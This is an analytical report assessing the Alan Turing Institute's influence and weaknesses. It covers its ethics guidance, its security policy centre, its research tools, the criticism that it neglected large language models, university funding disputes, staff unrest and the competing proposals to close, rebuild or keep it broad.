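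The panel described the institute's ethics teams as relatively new and said that any ethical insights they developed should feed into the institute's own research "as a matter of course", which implies that they did not always do so. This was a "suggested action", the mildest of the panel's three kinds of advice, and the panel gave no examples of research that had gone wrong. The practice has been followed at least once, when researchers at Imperial College London used the institute's ethical assurance platform while developing software for simulating patients' hearts, a project connected with the institute's own work on digital twins (computer models of physical systems).

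The Alan Turing Institute's hate speech researchers submitted *Written evidence (DAD0063)* to a House of Lords committee. Ofcom, the communications regulator, also commissioned them to write a report on online hate, according to the University of Southampton's *Web Science Doctoral Student co-authors Ofcom report* (2021). The report covered video-sharing sites under an earlier European directive rather than the Online Safety Bill, which became law in 2023. The institute's online safety team later responded to an Ofcom consultation.

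The bill's main idea, a legal duty of care enforced by a regulator, came from outside the institute. Carnegie UK (2023), a charitable foundation, says it created the approach, and names its trustee William Perrin and the law professor Lorna Woods among those who worked on it. Carnegie UK has an interest in claiming credit, but *The Online Safety Bill*, by the law firm Burness Paull, also traces the framework to Woods and Perrin. The institute can fairly claim to have supplied evidence to Parliament and the regulator, but these documents don't give enough support for a claim that it contributed directly to the bill.

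The institute's security policy centre, the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), works more closely with the people it advises. The 2023 panel singled out the centre's work as something a university could not easily have done, because it brought policymakers together with researchers from many fields. Critics of the institute have also praised the centre. In 2023-24 GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence for the government, commissioned CETaS to study how AI could support national security decisions. CETaS ran an exercise to see how senior decision-makers would respond to intelligence reports based on AI, which the institute described as the first study of its kind.

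CETaS concluded that AI could help analysts process data faster and more accurately but could also worsen bias and uncertainty, and it called for more guidance for those who use it. Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, said the government would "carefully consider" the findings, which was an endorsement but not a change of policy. Any change in how the agencies work might well be secret, so the public record could understate the centre's influence. In November 2026 CETaS published a roadmap on AI sovereignty, a subject close to what ministers had asked the institute to concentrate on, but it is too recent to judge by its effects.

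The policy programme has been less secure than CETaS. Pearson reports in *The Risk of Inequity is Always There, Wherever You've Got AI* that Margetts left in June 2025. That September, in a question reproduced by Parallel Parliament, a peer asked the government about the programme's "potential closure", given that both co-directors had left. In spring 2026 the newest item on the programme's impacts page was from February 2025, though the institute may just have stopped updating the page. If the programme has shrunk, the institute has cut back the part of its work with the best record of official adoption.

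### Research and tools in use

Some of the institute's software has named users. Since 2018 Omar Guerrero has led the development of a model that simulates how government spending affects measures of a country's development. The institute reports that the State of Mexico and the United Nations Development Programme in Colombia have adopted it. Mauricio Ruiz, a UN official, said he had used it to help Colombia's government understand the likely results of its policies and how best to allocate its budget. This comes close to the highest level of influence, but Ruiz did not name a budget decision that had changed, and his testimonial appears in the institute's own annual report.

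DSIT also based a pilot fund on an AI skills framework from the institute. The fund helps small and medium-sized firms pay for staff training, and it is stronger evidence of government use than exists for most of the institute's ethics guidance.

The better-known research projects are mostly at an earlier stage, and the institute shares the credit for all of them. Project Bluebird, with the air traffic service NATS and the University of Exeter, is developing AI for air traffic control. The 2023 panel said that it had produced the world's first AI system able to control a section of airspace "in live trials". The institute's annual report describes a more limited test, in which human controllers and AI agents worked together in the summer of 2023 on situations based on historical data, inside a simulation of British airspace. This is still useful research, because such a system needs to be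 tested in simulation before it handles passenger flights, but it is some way from use in a control room.

IceNet, which the institute started with the British Antarctic Survey, forecasts Arctic sea ice, and the institute's plans still included such forecasting in October 2025. The institute is also developing FastNet, an AI model for global weather forecasting, with the Met Office, the national weather service. By 2024 the institute considered FastNet about as accurate as the Met Office's global model for variables such as temperature, humidity and pressure. FastNet could also be faster, because conventional models need a great deal of computing power. In spring 2026 the institute still listed it as a research project.

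The Turing Way is a free online handbook, begun in 2019, on how to do data science that is ethical, collaborative and reproducible, meaning that other researchers can repeat the work and get the same result. The 2023 panel thought it excellent but could not tell how far its influence had spread, even within the institute, and recommended more publicity. In June 2023 the institute started a six-month programme to help organisations apply the handbook. The first group's five members came from the British Antarctic Survey, Genomics England, the Office for National Statistics, Energy Systems Catapult and the logistics company DigiHaul. The five resulting case studies show how the handbook is used better than a count of its readers would, but five organisations are a small sample for a resource intended for data scientists everywhere.

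## What researchers, think tanks, staff and politicians concluded

Officials adopted the institute's ethics guidance, but this did little for its reputation among AI companies and think tanks. Its most damaging critics judged it on large language models, which ChatGPT made famous in late 2022 and on which the institute had done little work.

### Missing large language models

In 2023 Martin Goodson called the institute "at best irrelevant to the development of modern AI in the UK". The writer Alex Chalmers quotes the remark in his essay *How not to build an AI Institute* (2025). Goodson was active in the Royal Statistical Society but came from a private company, Evolution AI. In a podcast, *Practical Data Science & The UK's AI Roadmap*, he described a disconnect between the priorities of AI start-ups and those of government and academia. He was judging the institute by the standards of someone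 who builds commercial products, which give little weight to work such as sea ice forecasting.

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, complained more broadly the same year that official advisers had missed both the transformer, the design underlying modern language models, and its use in those models "until ChatGPT was headline news". It found the same gap in the latest AI strategies of the University of Cambridge and the government. Chalmers adds that the government's AI Council, made up mostly of senior academics, left language models out of its 2021 roadmap. Most of the people advising ministers therefore missed the same development as the Turing Institute, but this only partly excuses it, because one reason to have a national institute is to spot such things early.

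Chalmers, an editor at the magazine Works in Progress, went further, writing that until early 2023 the institute's output "did not mention language models at all". Taken literally, this is wrong. In 2021 Hosseini, Beelen, Colavizza and Coll Ardanuy, a team based largely at the institute, published *Neural Language Models for Nineteenth-Century English*, which describes models they trained on books from 1760 to 1900. But these were small models for studying historical texts, and the paper does not show that anyone at the institute expected a system like ChatGPT or warned ministers about one.

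The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that language models were not a priority. Chalmers found one reference to them in the 66 pages of the Alan Turing Institute's 2023 strategy, Turing 2.0. The only talk on generative AI at the institute's conference that year was by Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic. Six months after the strategy came out, the Alan Turing Institute (2023) told a House of Lords inquiry that the strategy was meant to take advantage of language models in health, the environment, defence and other areas, but there was little sign of this in Turing 2.0 itself.

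The institute's senior researchers replied that the models had taken everyone by surprise. "Hindsight is a wonderful thing," said Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford professor who directed its foundational AI research from 2022 to 2024. Chalmers answers that British newspapers covered OpenAI's decision to hold back its GPT-2 model in 2019, and that a widely read annual survey of AI discussed language models that year. Jean Innes, then the institute's incoming chief executive, came close to agreeing with Chalmers when she told peers that the models had been "current in the research community for some time" and that what was new was public awareness, according to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023).

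Wooldridge's defence is more convincing about the models' abilities than about their existence. Many senior British academics doubted that deep learning, the method behind the models, would keep improving as systems got larger, which was a respectable scientific opinion in 2019. It is harder to explain why nobody prominent at the institute argued that it would.

Adrian Smith, the outgoing chief executive, replied that the institute had briefed officials, provided training, held roundtables and given media interviews. That shows it responded once the subject was urgent, but the critics were complaining about the years before. Chalmers also made one mistake in this part of his argument. Wooldridge had admitted in January 2025 that he had not heard of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Chalmers cited this as a lapse by the institute's most senior AI researcher, then had to add that Wooldridge had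 left the previous summer.

### What the core grant could have bought

The institute did not have the money to build a leading model, if that is what its critics meant it should have done. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a British company that releases open models, told the Lords committee that GPT-4, one of the most advanced models of the time, had cost something like $100 million to train and develop. That was about £80 million, more than five years of the institute's core grant at the 2023 rate and about one and a half times its whole income for the year to March 2023. Innes told the same hearing that most cutting-edge work was happening in industrial labs, whose budgets for staff and computing made the old ways of doing things inadequate.

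Cheaper work was possible, though. Brooks said his team had adapted Llama 2, an open model from Meta, within days of its release, and that people had downloaded their version about 300,000 times in a month. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who chaired the government's new Frontier AI Taskforce, said he had found only one researcher with a machine learning background when he arrived at DSIT, but had ten people with experience of the most advanced AI eleven weeks later. Even with £100 million and a mandate from the prime minister, he had to recruit people who could earn ten times as much in industry. But if each earned £150,000 a year, ten researchers would have cost only a tenth of the institute's core grant.

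The institute can therefore be blamed for not having a small group that followed the leading labs, tested their models and told ministers what to expect. The government set up such a group elsewhere, and the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, followed in November 2023. Chalmers attributes the institute's creation to dissatisfaction with the advice from universities.

In October 2026 the institute advertised for a scientist in "sovereign language modelling", which suggests it is now trying to enter the field. With a core grant of about £20 million a year, it could plausibly adapt an open model for British defence users, but it would need a much larger sponsor to train a rival to the best American models.

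### A diffuse programme and too much ethics

In April 2025 the institute had 101 projects and planned to close or hand over almost a quarter of them, according to a press report summarised in Slashdot's *Alan Turing Institute Plans Revamp in Face of Criticism and Technological Change*. It had about 433 employees, including administrators, or roughly four per project, although university academics also worked on many of the projects. Innes said in an interview quoted by Slashdot that the institute had some great achievements but needed "a much more focused agenda on a small number of problems". More than 75 projects would have survived the cuts, which is still a lot for such an agenda unless most of them served the same few missions.

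Chalmers considers some of the institute's commercial projects to be drift, including forecasting demand for flights with British Airways, working on telecoms fraud with Accenture, and improving game recommendations for Samsung phones. He doesn't dispute the quality of this work, but he asks why a national institute was doing it when the companies could have hired academics or consultants directly. He describes the institute as a taxpayer-subsidised consultancy. This is a serious objection, because the work might have been done without public money, though commercial contracts also brought in the outside income that the institute's funders wanted.

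Politicians share the blame for the institute's breadth. Chalmers reports that the government gave it a role in distributing financial technology funding before it opened, and that it acquired a data ethics group because of a select committee's 2016 report. In April 2018 a minister promised to support its expansion into "the national academic institute for AI and data science", according to Hansard (2018), the official record of Parliament. A former insider told Chalmers that "there was never a superordinate goal".

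He also argues that ethics and social science crowded out technical work. In his view, the institute's publications from 2018 onwards tended to restate familiar problems, such as the risks of facial recognition in policing, and to survey public opinion. He contrasts this with the Vector Institute in Toronto, which built a free tool that finds and corrects biased training data. A staff member told him that the policy programmes had "some of the wooliest outputs imaginable", and a former insider said that many technical academics "just got fed up and walked away".

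All of these sources are anonymous. Chalmers says he spoke to current and former insiders, research funders, academics and civil servants, but does not say how many or how he found them, so readers cannot tell whether he heard a common opinion or a few strong ones. His most striking story also comes from an anonymous source, a former government insider who says the institute took 18 months over an analysis for the Covid pandemic that a competent team could have finished in one month. This is one person's account of one project, though it is consistent with the 2023 review panel's finding that some officials thought the institute too slow.

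Chalmers does not show that ethics work crowded out technical research. He gives no figures for what the institute spent on each and names no projects that lost money to the policy programme. The ethics teams also produced much of the work that public bodies adopted. Innes told the Lords committee that the guidance on explaining AI decisions had been "very widely downloaded", but claimed only that it was "a useful contribution to the debate".

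At the same hearing Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer, complained to Hogarth that his taskforce had no ethicist on its advisory board. Ministers had built the taskforce for technical expertise, and within three months it faced the opposite criticism. Chalmers's argument that many think tanks could do ethics work is stronger, although few of them could have published guidance jointly with a regulator.

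### What the founding universities got back

One charge is that the five founding universities ran the institute for their own benefit. Chalmers writes that in 2019 they paid in £5 million and received £9.8 million in grants, while the newer partner universities paid in £8 million and received less than £4 million.

| Universities in 2019 | Paid in (£m) | Received in grants (£m) | Received per £1 paid in |
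|---|---|---|---|
| Five founders | 5.0 | 9.8 | £1.96 |
| Newer partners | 8.0 | under 4.0 | under £0.50 |
| All | 13.0 | under 13.8 | under £1.06 |

The £5 million is consistent with what the founders had agreed to contribute, if they paid in equal instalments over five years. Chalmers does not break down the receipts by project or say how many years the grants covered. On his figures, the universities as a group got back about what they had paid. The founders' surplus of £4.8 million was close to the newer partners' shortfall of just over £4 million. The complaint is therefore mostly about how universities shared money among themselves, and less about a transfer from the taxpayer.

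The comparison may also look worse than it should because it covers only one year. Eight universities joined only in 2018 and had little time to start projects. Chalmers himself says the founders made a "loss" in their first couple of years.

He also calls the surplus a profit, but a research grant isn't profit, because the university has to spend it on a particular project's researchers, equipment and overheads, and often loses money doing so. As Chalmers explains elsewhere in the essay, research councils typically pay about 80% of a project's full cost, and the university has to find the rest. If the institute had paid at that rate, £9.8 million of grants would have supported £12.25 million of research, and the founders would have had to add £2.45 million. They would still have gained researchers, papers and prestige, which universities value highly.

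Even if the founding universities made no profit, they had a conflict of interest, because they sat on the board, held a veto and competed for the institute's money. A former insider described them to Chalmers as "customers and suppliers", and he says that in practice each university's liaison director tried to win as much money as possible for their own university. It is unclear whether the founders took more than their share, since Cambridge, Oxford and University College London would do well in almost any research competition. Comparing their share of the institute's grants with their share of similar EPSRC grants would help to answer this, but Chalmers does not make that comparison.

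Some academics at the founding universities disliked the arrangement too. In his slides *Ten years of Turing* (2025), Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge computer scientist who worked at the institute, called the original set-up "daft" because it was "exclusive, and fragmented at same time". With hindsight, he would have included all universities from the first day and not put the institute in London. He was proud of its research engineering group and The Turing Way, but he blamed the funders for a "broken" partnership model and a five-year review that came two years late and produced an ambiguous report. He also complained that "noisy side channels from government" undermined the independence of research.

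The universities' relations with the institute got worse as it cut projects. In September 2025 a parliamentary question referred to claims that universities were threatening to sue over cancelled partnerships. The science minister, Lord Vallance, neither confirmed nor denied the claims in his answer, reproduced by Parallel Parliament. He said the institute was a separate legal entity and was handling the changes itself.

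### Staff, peers and ministers

In December 2024, 93 employees, more than a fifth of the staff, signed a letter expressing no confidence in the institute's leaders. They described a "catastrophic decline in trust" and thought the institute's survival was in question. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, quoted the letter in the House of Lords the following May, in a debate published by Parallel Parliament. He added that three of the institute's four science and innovation directors and its chief technology officer had resigned.

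Chalmers wrote in UnHerd in August 2025, after another round of staff complaints, that they came from people whose projects the institute had cut and who might lose their jobs. That may well explain some of the anger, but self-interested complaints can still be correct. It also explains the directors' resignations less well. The letter is good evidence that many employees had lost confidence in the managers, but it has little bearing on whether the managers were right to cut projects.

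After Innes resigned, employees still called for a total change in leadership, according to Times Higher Education's *UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025). Peter Kyle had also asked for new leaders, but his reason was that he wanted the institute to narrow its work faster.

Parliament has asked questions about the institute, but no select committee of either house appears to have published an assessment of it as a whole. The peers who spoke about it were mostly sympathetic and often had a connection with the field. Lord Clement-Jones, who credited it with "an enormously valuable track record", had chaired the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which published *AI in the UK* (2018). Baroness Blackwood, who suggested that the institute could prepare civil servants and regulators for AI, declared that she was a former trustee. Lord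 Patel, a crossbencher, partly blamed poor governance for its troubles and asked how the government would make sure that reform worked this time.

The tone was harsher by September 2025, when Lord Fox, another Liberal Democrat, said that an institute which should be "a powerhouse of sovereign capability" seemed to be "descending into chaos and internecine struggle", according to Hansard (2025). Vallance replied that the changes recommended in 2023 were under way. He said he was confident that the institute would become much better at the engineering needed to turn research into useful products for defence, climate or healthcare. That list was broader than Kyle's letter had suggested two months earlier.

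Vallance's written answers that month were more guarded. Asked about the possible closure of the public policy programme, he said that the institute was independent and was handling its consultations internally, according to Parallel Parliament. He did not defend the programme or promise that it would continue. He gave much the same answer about the whistleblowing complaint. But he wrote in another answer that the government was working closely with UKRI and the institute to carry out Kyle's vision. Ministers were treating the institute as independent when asked about its staff or closures but as an instrument of policy when they discussed its purpose, which makes it difficult to say who was responsible for the results.

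### Close it, rebuild it or keep it broad

The proposed remedies follow from what their authors thought a national institute was for.

| Proposal | Who made it | What would happen to the institute |
|---|---|---|
| Replace it | Tony Blair and William Hague, 2023 | A national AI laboratory would take its place |
| Keep the security work | Chalmers, 2025 | CETaS, its security policy centre, would survive, perhaps beside the AI Security Institute |
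| Rebuild it around defence | Centre for British Progress, 2025 | The government would dismantle it and start again with new leaders |
| Keep it broad | Wendy Hall and other critics of the defence focus, 2025 | It would go on serving many fields |

Blair and Hague, a former Conservative leader, wanted a "Cern for AI", modelled on the European physics laboratory. Times Higher Education's *Blair and Hague urge creation of new national AI laboratory* (2023) reported that the aim was to reduce Britain's heavy reliance on Google DeepMind for AI research. This is the only one of the four proposals that directly addresses the criticism about language models. It would also have been by far the most expensive, given what GPT-4 cost. Closing the institute would have freed only about £15 million a year in core funding towards it.

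The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, published its plan in the same month as Kyle's letter. It argued that the institute needed a "complete overhaul" of leadership and governance to play a "credible role" in AI and national security, according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank* (2025). Defence is a sensible core if the test is whether the institute does work that would not happen otherwise, because universities find it hard to do secret work, and even Chalmers praises the institute's record on defence. But a defence institute would find it harder to bring the country's researchers together, since much of its work would be closed to them.

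Hall's case for a broad institute rests on that role. She also has a stake in it, because she co-wrote the 2017 review that led the institute to take on AI and has helped to lead Responsible AI, a publicly funded programme run from Southampton, one of the institute's partner universities. Most reviewers and ministers complained about the institute's breadth, so those who agree with her have to explain why a broad institute would do better this time. A new constitution and a larger grant might be part of the answer, but the institute had both for little more than a year before Kyle asked it to change direction.

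The government has since adopted parts of several of these plans without closing the institute. Defence is moving to the centre of the institute's work, while the AI Security Institute tests the most advanced models. UKRI is investing up to £60 million in two new AI research labs, starting with about £8 million each, and expects them to work alongside the institute. With one funder paying for several bodies in the same field, the institute has a greater need to show what it can do that the others can't.
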